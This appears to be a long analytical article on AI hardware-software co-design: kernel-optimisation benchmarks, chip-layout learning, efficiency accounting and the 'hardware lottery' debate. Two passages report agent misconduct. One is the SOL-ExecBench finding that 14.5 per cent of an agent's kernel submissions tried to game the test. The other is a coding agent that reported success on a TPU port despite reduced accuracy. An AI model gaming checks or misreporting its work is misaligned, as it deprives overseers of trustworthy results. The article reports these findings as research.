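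*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), from Nvidia, addresses this by running most kernels on about 16 combinations of batch size and text length. It also replaces the speed-up with a score based on the hardware's limit, calculated from the operations and bytes a task needs, as in the roofline model. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. Nvidia's own agent had a median score of 0.73. A limit of this kind also exposes impossible results. A kernel that really computes ReLU has to read every number and write one back, so it can't run 374 times faster than a program that does little else.

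Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5 per cent of their agent's submissions as attempts to game the test. They now run each kernel in a separate process, scan its code for known tricks, empty the cache between runs and lock the chip's clock speed. They also dropped problems whose wording let an agent skip the work. These checks catch tricks that are already known, but a stronger model may find others.

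### Walls: letting the chip vary too

A kernel search assumes a fixed chip, but Ding and Shang's method varies the chip as well as the software. It treats the joint minimisation over software and hardware as a series of increases in the chip's capacity. Ding and Shang call each capacity limit, such as the number of registers, a wall.

The algorithm, wall relaxation, starts from a chip within the permitted area and has a solver find the best software for it. It then goes through five steps:

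1. Remove each wall completely in the model and solve for the software again. If the program gets no faster, ignore that wall for now.
2. Move each remaining wall outwards by one or two steps, and also try pairs of them, solving for the software each time.
3. Buy the change that saves the most time per unit of chip area.
4. Test the new design. If the saving differs from the prediction, correct the cost model and calculate the prices again.
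5. Take back any capacity that the new software doesn't use, and repeat.

Suppose adding registers would save 10 units of time and take up 2 units of area, while adding on-chip memory would save 15 and take up 5. The registers save 5 units of time per unit of area and the memory saves 3, so the algorithm adds the registers first.

This greedy procedure can stop too early. Ding and Shang give an example in which program A takes 10 units of time and fits the present chip, while program B takes 1 but needs twice as much of two different resources. Removing either resource limit alone doesn't admit B, so the first step dismisses both changes, although removing both limits would make the design ten times as fast. The stalled team had the same problem, since neither the programmers nor the engineers could gain anything alone. A variant of the algorithm also removes limits in pairs, which solves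 this case but requires more calculation. It would still miss improvements that require removing three limits together.

In a test on Ventus, the simulated GPU design, wall relaxation could choose among 12 combinations of register capacities. It found the best one both for reading prompts, which became 2.77 times as fast as on the small starting chip, and for generation, which became 1.60 times as fast. Trying all 12 chips would have found the best design too, with at most four more solver runs. The experiment confirms that the steps work, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the algorithm can handle the millions of combinations that make chip design hard.

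All the gains from changing the chip were estimated with simulators or models, and only the software results on GB10 were measured on a physical chip. For Ventus, simulators gave the running times and a model gave the chip areas. For Gemmini, another accelerator design, an analytical model predicted 17 per cent less energy and 29 per cent less area than an earlier search method at the same speed. The parts of the method were run in separate studies, and no agent has yet taken one design through all of them.

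### The dispute over learned chip layout

Google has used machine learning for longer to lay out real chips, which means deciding where each component goes. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a program trained by reinforcement learning could place a chip's large memory blocks in under six hours. It placed them one at a time and was rewarded for short wires and little crowding. The researchers wrote that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts in power, speed and area, and that training on earlier chips made it better at new ones.

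Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce this in 2023. Google had released only part of the code, so they rebuilt the rest. A commercial design tool generally did better than Google's program, and so did simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes. Annealing keeps every improvement and accepts some changes for the worse, but fewer as the search goes on. The team also found that Google's method received starting positions from another commercial tool and gave worse results without them. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who then worked for a maker of such tools, argued that the *Nature* paper reported results on too few chips that outsiders could examine.

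Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in 2024 that Cheng's team had not pre-trained the method on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too soon. By then, Google had used the method, now called AlphaChip, in three generations of TPUs. In the first generation it placed 10 blocks, with wires on average 3.2 per cent shorter than in the human experts' layouts. In the third it placed 25 blocks, with wires 6.2 per cent shorter. *Nature* investigated the original AlphaChip paper, published an addendum in 2024 and did not retract it.

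The reply weakens the 2023 test, since a method that learns from earlier designs should be tested after it has learned from them. But the chip designs Google used for training were secret, and its best evidence comes from comparisons that nobody outside the company can repeat. Repeated use in TPUs shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that reinforcement learning beats the best conventional tool given the same time and computing power, which is what the critics dispute. The argument resembles the one over kernels, because Google compared its program with human experts and the critics wanted a stronger baseline.

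### Cheap kernels and expensive chips

Automation has made kernels much faster and cheaper to write. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve replaced weeks of expert work with days of automated experiments, and Anthropic reports about the same figures for Mythos. GPT-6 Astra spent about ten minutes writing the attention kernel that matched FlashInfer, and GPU tests took up to another 55 minutes. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, so a search that generates ten million tokens costs $500, plus charges for input and GPU time.

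Chips have become more expensive to design. The consultancy International Business Strategies put the cost of designing a complex chip at $300 million for the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing, $540 million for 5 nanometres and $725 million for 2 nanometres. These are rough estimates for the most ambitious designs and include software and testing. A company that reuses older circuits pays far less. Development time is harder to reduce, and Ding and Shang write that a new chip takes years.

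A language model can shorten some of that work, such as writing or checking circuit descriptions, but manufacturing the chip still takes months. This also slows feedback. An agent can time a kernel within seconds, while a new chip exists only in simulation until the company has paid for it. In Ding and Shang's attention test, the formula for predicting speed was off by a factor of nearly three at the longest text length. A single run of the kernel revealed the error, but an error of that size in a chip could remain hidden until after manufacture.

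Cheap search therefore favours loose co-design for now, because a company can afford new kernels for every model and every chip it buys, including those with too few users to justify an expert's time.

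## How much of the efficiency gain came from co-design

A more efficient method may need fewer operations, less time, less energy or less money, and a gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the others. FlashAttention does 13 per cent more operations than standard attention but finishes in about a sixth of the time. A chip that works twice as fast at three times the price saves time but makes each result more expensive. Co-design mainly raises peak speed and utilisation, which cuts time and energy. The best-known estimates of algorithmic progress count only operations, so they miss most of the gain from co-design.

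### An efficient network that ran slowly

EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers from 2019, reached high accuracy with unusually few operations. It filters each channel of an image separately, whereas an ordinary convolution combines all the channels. This reduces arithmetic, but these layers do few operations per byte moved to or from memory, so a GPU spends most of its time waiting for data. Engineers who tried EfficientNet found it slower than older networks, and many went back to the older ones.

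Lavin (2024), in *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the problem on an Nvidia A5000 GPU. EfficientNet reached 5 to 8 per cent of the chip's peak speed. ConvFirst, a network that Lavin designed together with its kernels, reached 47 to 55 per cent according to the paper's summary and 45 to 55 per cent in its detailed results. Three networks of almost equal accuracy show how operations and time can diverge:

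| Network | Accuracy | Multiply-adds per image (billion) | Share of peak | Time for 128 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B4 | 82.9% | 4.5 | 7.4% | 203.7 ms |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 82.7% | 7.4 | 30.6% | 80.6 ms |
| ConvFirst Tiny | 82.8% | 3.2 | 44.7% | 24.1 ms |

EfficientNet uses about 40 per cent fewer operations than ConvNeXt, a simpler network known for its speed, but takes two and a half times as long to run. ConvFirst is 8.5 times as fast as EfficientNet, with a factor of 1.4 from fewer operations and a factor of 6 from better hardware utilisation. It is 3.3 times as fast as ConvNeXt, and more of that gain comes from fewer operations (a factor of 2.3) than from better utilisation (a factor of 1.5).

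ConvFirst's kernels compute a whole block of layers at once and keep the intermediate results on the chip. If a GPU ran the largest ConvFirst layer by layer, memory traffic would limit it to 36 per cent of peak. The fused kernels raise that limit to 97 per cent. Lavin writes that anyone testing ConvFirst with standard software would have judged it inferior and discarded it. To suit the chip, the network filters channels in groups of eight, the smallest width that fits Nvidia's matrix instruction, although groups of four were more accurate for the same amount of arithmetic in small tests. The network and software were therefore co-designed in the strict sense, but the GPU was fixed.

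The comparison is somewhat unfair to EfficientNet, which ran on PyTorch's compiler while ConvFirst had hand-written kernels. Lavin also wrote a fused kernel for the kind of block EfficientNet uses, which would presumably have narrowed the gap had the comparison used it. Some of ConvFirst's running time is an estimate, because a few layers had no fused kernel yet.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Nvidia's K20X of 2012 had a peak speed of 3.94 trillion operations per second, and its H100 reaches about 4,000 trillion. *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (Hot Chips, 2023) divides this thousandfold gain among its causes, and *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the breakdown to the B200. Both breakdowns come from Nvidia, where Bill Dally is chief scientist.

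| Cause | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Larger chip | – | 2 |
| All together | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Better manufacturing contributed only a factor of 2.5 to the first thousandfold gain. The remaining factor of 400 came from fitting the chip to neural networks. By Dally's figures, an instruction's overhead takes 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic if the instruction does a single multiply-and-add, but only about a quarter as much if it does a matrix operation.

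Researchers get much of the 400-fold gain only if they adapt their networks to short number formats and 2:4 sparsity, so this is loose co-design, with hardware and networks each adapted to the other.

These are also peak speeds, for 32-bit operations in 2012 and for 8-bit operations on the H100 with matrices in which half the entries are zero. In 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second, 250 times the 2012 figure. Memory bandwidth rose far less, from 250 billion to 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a program limited by memory bandwidth would have become only about 13 times as fast if it kept the same number format.

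Dally reports that the B200 has 5,000 times the performance per chip of the K20X but 1,250 times the efficiency. If efficiency means work per unit of energy, the B200 draws about four times as much power.

### Energy per prompt and gains on unchanged hardware

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, down by a factor of 33 from a year earlier. They attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. They all work at Google, and the figures come from the company's internal records.

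Elsworth and colleagues list several likely causes of the 23-fold gain, including mixture-of-experts designs, shorter number formats, small models trained to imitate larger ones, and the co-design of models and TPUs. They don't say how much co-design or any other cause contributed.

Google's median energy per prompt can also exaggerate a change in energy use. Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt, then reports the average for whichever model serves the middle prompt. Suppose a service has a large model that uses 1 watt-hour per prompt and a small one that uses 0.1. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 45 to 55 per cent, the median falls by 90 per cent, but total energy for the same number of prompts falls by only 15 per cent. Google doesn't report how much such shifts contributed to the fall in its median.

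The accelerators used 58 per cent of the 0.24 watt-hours. Host processors and their memory used 25 per cent, idle machines 10 per cent, and cooling and other overhead 8 per cent. Doubling only the accelerators' efficiency would therefore save 29 per cent of the total. The total excludes training, users' devices and the network outside Google.

MLPerf, an industry benchmark with common rules, gives clearer evidence about software, because companies sometimes test the same machine again. Nvidia compares two rounds, six months apart, on its GB300 system:

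| Model and test | First round (tokens per second per GPU) | Second round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, with response-time limits | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without limits | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with limits | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without limits | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

The best result, from the cloud company Nebius, cut the cost per token by more than 60 per cent. Nvidia credits faster and fewer kernels and a better division of attention work among the GPUs. DeepSeek-R1 was new to the benchmark in the first round, so part of its gain probably came from fixing immature software. The response-time limits halved its throughput at first but reduced it by only 18 per cent six months later.

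Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a further software gain of up to 1.6 times in September 2026, and the new Vera Rubin system was up to 3.7 times as fast as the GB300. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* warns against comparing such figures across companies, because Nvidia's 2.7-fold gain came from software on an unchanged chip, while AMD's 3.1-fold gain came from a new chip.

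Prices have fallen faster still. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Competition and cheaper hardware account for part of this. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they control for competition by looking only at open models, which many companies can serve, and then divide out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining drop still reflects better kernels and serving software as well as better models.

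None of these figures isolates the benefit of co-design in the strict sense. Isolating it would require measuring all four combinations of old and new chip with old and new algorithm. Nvidia's and Google's comparisons measure the old chip and algorithm against the new chip and algorithm, and MLPerf's repeat tests change only the software. Lavin comes closest, by showing how a new network would perform with ordinary kernels.

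### Compute-equivalent gains

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the operations needed to reach the same result. If an old method needs 6 × 10¹⁸ operations and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 3.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Later work summarises this as a 22,000-fold gain, but that figure is very uncertain. Halving every eight months would take about nine and a half years to produce it. Over the same period, halving times of 14 and 5 months, the ends of the 95 per cent interval, would produce gains of about 300-fold and 9-million-fold.

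Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025, revised version) looked for these gains by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more training it then needed. Rescaling the activations before each layer instead of after it reduced the training needed by a factor of 1.87. The AdamW optimiser, which sets a separate step size for every weight, reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent, and a newer way of encoding the tokens' positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The schedule for lowering the learning rate made less than 5 per cent difference.

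Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold efficiency gain from the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before the transformer, to the complete modern transformer. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching away from the LSTM, had predicted a 21.7-fold gain. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute these gaps to the way parts of a design depend on one another. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping only the engine overstates how much engines have improved.

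Rough estimates from other research for mixture of experts (2x), better data (3x) and better tokenization (1.6x) bring the combined gain to about 76x, far below 22,000x.

### Gains that grow with scale

The missing factor may come from improvements that are worth more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and fitted each family's loss, its error in predicting text, with the formula

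loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is the number of training operations, and 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. To match a transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs a number of operations proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, so it becomes about 2.4 times as large with each tenfold increase in C. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as many to reach a lower one.

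The other change that depends on scale is how developers divide a larger computing budget between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of the increase to enlarge the model. With ten times the operations, the model would be 5.4 times as large and train on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The two recipes give similar results for small models and diverge for large ones.

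Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both changes to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's recipe | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

Logarithms turn multiplied factors into sums, so each factor has a share of the total. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88 per cent of it. The total is a factor of 6.5 below 22,000, a gap that better data, tokenisation or many small improvements might explain. The total is also well within Ho and colleagues' interval.

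### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million weights and the largest LSTMs 20.5 million. The runs took around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates to about 100,000 times as many operations. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. A looser version of the test gives a range of 17 to 2,160,000, but it also shifts the curves away from the measured losses.

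The fitted curves match the data closely, so the larger risk is that the LSTM was poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few have tried to scale LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might improve faster with size, which would shrink the factor of 352. The team used a single LSTM layer because two did worse at every size they tested, but this may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

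The estimates changed between the paper's first version and its revision. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the first version, extrapolates to 2025, while the revision stops at 2023. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, cites the first version's estimate of about a 91-fold gain for the transformer at 2017 scale, which the revision puts at 77-fold. The total gain of 3,360-fold could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. There is stronger evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, because this growth appears within the measured range.

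### Why the factors don't multiply

Nvidia's 1,000 and Ho and colleagues' 22,000 measure different things, so their product, 22 million, is not the total gain. Compute-equivalent gains count a 4-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one and ignore how fast a chip performs either. By that measure, FlashAttention is a slight loss and splitting a model across thousands of chips is no gain at all, though nobody could train the largest models in a reasonable time without such splitting. Gundlach and colleagues name both as advances that their method leaves out. Their factor of 352 also excludes the time that transformers save by processing a whole text in parallel.

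Multiplying the factors would also count some savings twice. Nvidia's factor of 1,000 includes savings from shorter number formats, and Google's factor of 23 probably does too. Other gains are offset by losses elsewhere. EfficientNet saved operations but lost more in utilisation, and when a chip's peak speed rises, old kernels can reach a smaller share of it. It is safe to multiply factors measured on the same runs, as Lavin's figures for operations and utilisation were.

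Hardware also enlarges the gains that researchers credit to algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that total algorithmic progress is only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. It reaches the thousands only in larger runs, which were made possible by faster chips, better kernels, parallel software and much larger budgets. Co-design thus contributes almost nothing directly to the 3,360-fold gain, but it helped researchers reach the scale at which that figure applies.

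### Forecasts and limits on training operations

If the main algorithmic gains depend on scale, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow algorithmic progress as well. Many forecasts instead assume that algorithms improve at a steady rate however much computing power developers have. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose training budgets grow about fourfold a year. The models' compute-equivalent gain rises by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

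The difference matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. Forethought discusses one that would set the limit at 10²⁴ operations and assumes that the operations needed for a given ability fall to a third each year. After five years, a run at the limit would match one that had needed 243 times as many operations. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought estimates that at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations the requirement halves only every 13 months, or falls by a factor of about 25 over five years. Almost all of the past progress behind that estimate came from the switch to transformers. A cap might therefore remain effective for longer than its designers expect, with less need to restrict research on algorithms.

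A weakness of this argument is that Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two studies with higher estimates, one of 7 at 10²² operations and the other of 20 at 10²⁰. Both operation counts are well below the proposed cap, so developers could still exploit such gains. Forethought also argues that the opposite policy, allowing larger runs while holding back algorithms, would work badly, because larger runs make the best new methods easier to spot.

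Better kernels make it cheaper to reach a cap on training operations, but they don't let a developer do more operations under it. On chips that can do 990 trillion operations per second and rent for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $2.8 million at 20 per cent utilisation and $1.4 million at 40 per cent. A cap on training also doesn't cover improvements from using more computation when a model answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth up to ten times the pre-training, at a much higher cost per answer.

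## The hardware lottery argument and its critics

In her 2020 essay, Hooker argues that the available hardware has often decided which ideas in computing win, and that this may be happening again. Transformers outperform older language models most clearly in large training runs, which became affordable through chips and software optimized for matrix multiplication. Few other methods have had hardware optimized for them.

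### Hooker's argument in steps

Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A research idea succeeds only if several conditions hold at once, and one missing condition is enough to sink it.
2. Suitable hardware and software are among these conditions.
3. Researchers rarely influence the hardware. By her figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so they treat existing chips as given.
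4. A good idea that runs badly on those chips looks like a bad idea, and researchers drop it.
5. Chips specialised for today's neural networks do little for other methods, which raises the cost of trying anything different.

Her oldest example is the analytical engine, a programmable computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he couldn't get components that were precise enough. Engineers rediscovered several of its principles a century later.

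These steps show only that a better idea can lose, not that one has lost. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. She also combines three claims that need different evidence: that hardware delays ideas, that it determines which of several rival ideas wins, and that specialisation makes both effects worse. Babbage's engine supports only the first claim, since no rival kind of programmable computer beat it.

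### How long did neural networks wait?

Hooker's main example of a delay is deep learning. Researchers had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation by 1989, but the field took more than two decades to accept deep networks. She blames the delay on CPUs, which move data through a narrow channel to memory and so handle large matrix multiplications badly.

The GPU experiments before 2012 allow a rough estimate of the delay. In 2010, Cireşan's team trained its networks 40 times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU. When general-purpose processors were improving by 50 per cent a year, they took about nine years to become 40 times as fast. Progress slowed after 2002, so a CPU one-fortieth as fast as a 2010 model would date from 2001 or earlier. A specialised chip with the same advantage over CPUs could therefore have trained those networks around then, nine or more years before Cireşan's team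 did.

Part of the 40-fold gain probably came from comparison with inefficient CPU code, so using the wrong kind of chip would have caused a shorter delay than the full gain implies. Better chips also could not have supplied the large sets of labelled photographs that later networks needed. In 1989 any computer, even a specialised chip, would have been far too slow for Cireşan's network. Hardware delayed neural networks, but the wrong kind of chip explains only part of the delay.

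### LISP, Prolog and the software lottery

Software can also favour one idea over another. LISP and Prolog, the main programming languages of artificial intelligence until the mid-1990s, handled logical expressions well, which suited symbolic AI, where answers are derived from stored facts and hand-written rules. Neural networks were cumbersome to write in either language, so most neural-network researchers used low-level languages such as C++. Better tools came slowly. Matlab gained a neural-network toolbox in the early 1990s, and Torch, the forerunner of PyTorch, appeared in 2002. Hooker concludes that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it easily fitted the available languages and machines.

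But researchers had chosen symbolic methods before they had languages suited to them. John McCarthy designed LISP in the late 1950s for symbolic AI, and the creators of Prolog wanted a language for logic. Both languages may have prolonged the lead of symbolic methods. C++ was also merely inconvenient for work on neural networks, which slow computers held back in any language.

Existing software can also cause a new chip to fail. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) describes EPIC, a processor design from the 1990s that relied on compilers to find instructions that could run at the same time. Compilers weren't good enough at this, and EPIC needed a new instruction set when most software was written for x86 processors. It failed commercially. Unusual AI chips face a similar problem because programmers rarely write software for chips that few people own.

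### Did the transformer win by luck?

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the transformer the "ultimate winner of the GPU era" because it turns its computation into matrix multiplication. On this view, massive parallelism hides how inefficiently the transformer learns from data.

Seol (2026) goes further in *The Giant Hippocampus*, arguing that GPU economics made the transformer the easiest choice and that the field mistook convenience for a discovery about intelligence. In image recognition, one of Seol's examples, a vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 pixel picture into 196 patches and processes them like words in a sentence. Convolutional networks, which have the local structure of images built in, had reached good results with far less data. Seol also denies that mixture-of-experts models add real variety, since their experts all have the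 same structure. The transformer's fit with GPUs may have helped it spread, but that doesn't show that its rivals were better.

In small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, LSTMs needed 8 to 29 times as many operations as transformers to reach the same loss. An unsuitable chip makes each operation slower but doesn't increase the number of operations a method needs, so speed on GPUs alone doesn't explain the transformer's lead.

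Hardware may still have had an indirect effect. Researchers have tuned large LSTMs far less than large transformers, perhaps because LSTMs are slow to train. Suppose two designs need the same number of operations, but one reaches 50 per cent of a chip's peak speed and the other 5 per cent. For the same money, a laboratory can test ten versions of the first design for every version of the second. After a few years the first will probably be better, even if the two started out equal. It would then outperform the second at the same number of operations, although its lead began as a difference in speed. Nobody has measured how much of the LSTM's deficit arose this way.

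Some of the tuning fits the model directly to the chip. *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) breaks the transformer into its matrix multiplications and gives rules for choosing dimensions that GPUs process efficiently.

Newer recurrent networks provide a fairer test because their designers adapted them to GPUs. The versions without attention were still worse than transformers at copying text exactly, because their state has a fixed size, which no chip would change. However, Nvidia's hybrid, which kept attention in only a few layers, beat the transformer. Attention therefore seems to have won on merit, but its use in every layer may have more to do with the hardware.

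### Moving code between chips

If specialisation makes it harder to stray from mainstream methods, one sign should be code that fails or slows down on another chip. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which Hooker co-wrote, measured this for TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX. The sample for each framework began with the 20 most-used functions and about 50 others, some popular and some obscure. Functions without a usable test were replaced or dropped, which left about 65 per framework. The study ran the frameworks' own tests on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU.

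| Framework | Functions that fail at least partly on the GPU | Functions that fail at least partly on the TPU | Functions slower on the TPU than on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

The last column covers only functions that ran on both chips. Popular functions were no more reliable, since 46 per cent of PyTorch's top 20 failed on the TPU. Functions most often failed because nobody had written a version of the operation for that chip.

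Of the PyTorch functions that did run, 81 per cent were more than ten times slower on the TPU. The worst case, a function that ranks numbers, went from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds, while a convolution took only 46 per cent longer. These slowdowns are weak evidence about real training, because the tests finish so quickly that delays such as compiling a program or moving data make up much of the time. A long training run can spread those delays over many steps. Mince and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

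On the same TPU, 44 per cent of PyTorch's functions failed, compared with only 3 per cent of JAX's. Google built JAX around the XLA compiler, while PyTorch's developers added support for XLA later in a separate library. The main obstacle was therefore missing software rather than the chip's specialised circuits, and engineers can write that software without changing the chip.

Later studies suggest the obstacle is shrinking, though unevenly. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) recombined pieces of about 4,000 real models into 100,000 test models and ran them on chips from five companies. AMD's chip accelerated as many PyTorch operations as Nvidia's, while Huawei's supported 17 per cent fewer and Apple's 34 per cent fewer. Outputs agreed with Nvidia's in 99.8 per cent of cases on AMD's chip and 99.6 per cent on Intel's, but only 95 per cent on Huawei's and 86 per cent on Apple's.

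Compilers can now generate many of the missing kernels. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that automatically generated kernels for MTIA, Meta's own accelerator, passed about 94.5 per cent of tests based on operations in ten of the company's models. Most of the remaining failures came from limits of the chip itself, so specialisation was the cause in those cases.

Language models can also write kernels for unfamiliar chips, but incompatible compilers and number types cause problems. In *KernelGenBench* (2026), such incompatibilities affected at least 10 of 110 operations on a chip from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX.

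### Ten projects moved by a coding agent

*From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) tested whole research projects instead of single functions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, moved ten PyTorch projects from an Nvidia GPU to a TPU. Eight preserved the original paper's main result or, if the GPU version already missed it, matched the GPU version. The median project cost $9.74 in model fees and took the agent 1.9 hours. These figures exclude the cost of running the chips and the time of the people who stepped in, on average 2.4 times per project.

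Of the agent's 70 runs, 53 failed, and about half of those failures produced no error message. The most common cause was inefficient execution, such as XLA repeatedly compiling the program.

In a separate test on four TPU chips, the agent reported success although accuracy had fallen from 86.53 to 84.89 per cent. The likely cause was gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set size. The GPU version clipped the gradient for the whole batch, while each TPU chip clipped its own before the chips averaged them. For example, if two chips have gradients of 4 and −2 and the limit is 1, averaging first gives 1, which needs no clipping. Clipping first gives 1 and −1, which average to 0, so the model learns nothing from that step. On a single TPU chip, where this problem can't arise, accuracy was 86.54 per cent.

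The software is also improving. In October 2026 Google and Meta released TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch on TPUs more directly. For one language model, the agent had to add only three files and could leave the original code unchanged. Training was 1.86 times as fast as on the GPU and cost 25 per cent less, with almost the same accuracy.

Sun and colleagues chose projects that looked feasible, so the success rate is probably optimistic. The two that fell short, BiLLM and CoFi, are both methods for compressing models. BiLLM cuts most weights to about one bit, and CoFi prunes weights. This would fit the idea that unusual methods are hard to move to other hardware, but two cases are weak evidence.

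These studies mostly measure how easily a company can switch chip suppliers, because they move fairly ordinary neural networks between chips that are all good at multiplying matrices. A direct test of Hooker's third claim would compare ordinary and unusual methods on successive generations of chips to see whether the gap between them widens.

Public records are also too incomplete to show which methods have benefited from which chips. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For more than 40 per cent of them, it found no public indication of which chips were used in training.

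### Does the method that uses the most computation win?

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton offers a different explanation for deep learning's success, arguing that general methods able to use more and more computation win in the end. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind apply this argument to the hardware lottery in Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers. If Sutton is right, deep learning won fairly, because it delivered better results as machines grew. A common type of chip may even make competition fairer, since everyone tests their ideas on the same hardware.

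Hooker doubted that enlarging neural networks would keep producing worthwhile gains. She cited two versions of an image classifier, where almost doubling the number of weights raised accuracy only from 78.8 to 80 per cent. Since 2020, language models have passed a trillion weights and kept improving, which supports Sutton's view over hers on this point.

However, the amount of computation a chip delivers depends on the method running on it. A GPU can do a thousand trillion operations per second only if they are mostly independent multiplications in large blocks. A method that uses 2 per cent of that capacity gets 20 trillion. Researchers who follow Sutton's rule therefore find the best method among those that suit the machine, but don't learn whether a different method would have worked better on a different machine.

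The shape of this computation is only partly a historical accident. Fetching a number from off-chip memory takes far more energy than calculating with it, so methods that use each number many times are more efficient on chips with separate memory. Long chains of dependent steps are slow on almost any chip. A different history of chip design might have produced other number formats or tile sizes, but large matrix multiplications would probably still have been efficient.

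Hooker's counterexample is the brain, which has about 85 billion neurons and uses no more energy than an electric shaver. It learns through local changes and doesn't fetch data from a separate memory. A very different kind of efficient machine is therefore physically possible, but nobody has yet found an algorithm for such a machine that competes with large transformers.

### Chips follow methods too

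Chip makers also respond to successful methods. Google designed its first TPU for networks it was already running, and Nvidia sped up exponentials after they had become a bottleneck in attention kernels. Hooker herself writes that hardware is "catching up" with machine learning. In 2020 she expected new chips or kernels to support irregular pruning and more flexible low-precision formats within a few generations. She was about half right, since chips now handle separate scales for small blocks of numbers, but Nvidia's sparse circuits still require a regular pattern of zeros.

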